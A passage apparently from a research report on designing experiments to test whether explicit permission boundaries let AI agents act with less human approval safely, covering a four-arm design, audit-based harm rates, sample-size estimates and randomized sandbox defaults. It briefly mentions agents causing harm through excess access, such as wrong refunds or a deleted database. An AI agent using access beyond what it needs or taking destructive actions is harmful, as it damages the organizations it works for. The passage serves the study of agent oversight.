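The claim about boundaries involves two changes at once, tighter access and less approval. A good study would separate them by comparing four arrangements:

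| | A person approves actions | Nobody approves actions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access | A | B |
| Narrow access | C | D |

Comparing B with D would show the effect of the boundary alone, and Teleport's survey roughly attempts this. But an organization that replaces approvals with a boundary moves from A to D, and none of the surveys compares A with D.

The shop could run this study by randomly assigning each complaint to an arrangement, which would spread difficult complaints and dishonest customers evenly across the arrangements. It would leave out B if that was too risky. A large company whose agents share systems could instead move whole teams from A to D on different dates, in random order. Teams that hadn't moved yet would be the comparison group, so the effect of a new model released halfway through wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the boundary.

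Logging would have to be equally good in every arrangement. Auditors who didn't know which arrangement had handled a complaint would check a random sample of completed work, including actions the boundary allowed. They would give each harm i a severity weight wᵢ on a scale fixed beforehand, and calculate

H = Σ wᵢ / number of completed tasks.

The study should also report total harm, which can rise even if H falls. It should report the number of tasks completed as well, because a boundary can look safe simply by blocking most of the work.

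The main obstacle is the number of refunds the shop would have to audit. Suppose narrow access halves the share of wrong refunds from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, the shop would have to audit about 4,700 refunds under each of the two arrangements. At 100 refunds a day, that would take three months, and at 15 checks an hour, the manager would spend more than 600 hours on them. If the harm were ten times rarer, the shop would have to audit about 47,000 refunds under each arrangement. Disasters such as a deleted database are rarer still, so a company would have to study them in simulations like ROGUE-AI or pool its records with those of many other companies.

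No published study seems to have tested in real organizations whether explicit permission boundaries let AI agents have more autonomy safely. Yan's experiment compared approval with standing rules, but the assistant was simulated and nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions came from real use, but users chose their own mode. ROGUE-AI has proper controls but doesn't measure ordinary work.

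The companies that sell agents are in the best position to run a randomized experiment, because they have the logs and can change a default setting for many customers at once. For example, Anthropic could turn on Claude Code's sandbox by default for a random half of new users and let anyone turn it off. Comparing the two halves as originally assigned would keep users' later choices from biasing the result.

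*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends working directly with companies that deploy agents to obtain audit data and records of failures caught before they did harm. Regulation may add some detail about individual cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice committed companies that sign it to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyze its root cause. Such reports could show how many serious incidents depended on access the agent didn't need. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the agents that had the same access but caused no such incident.
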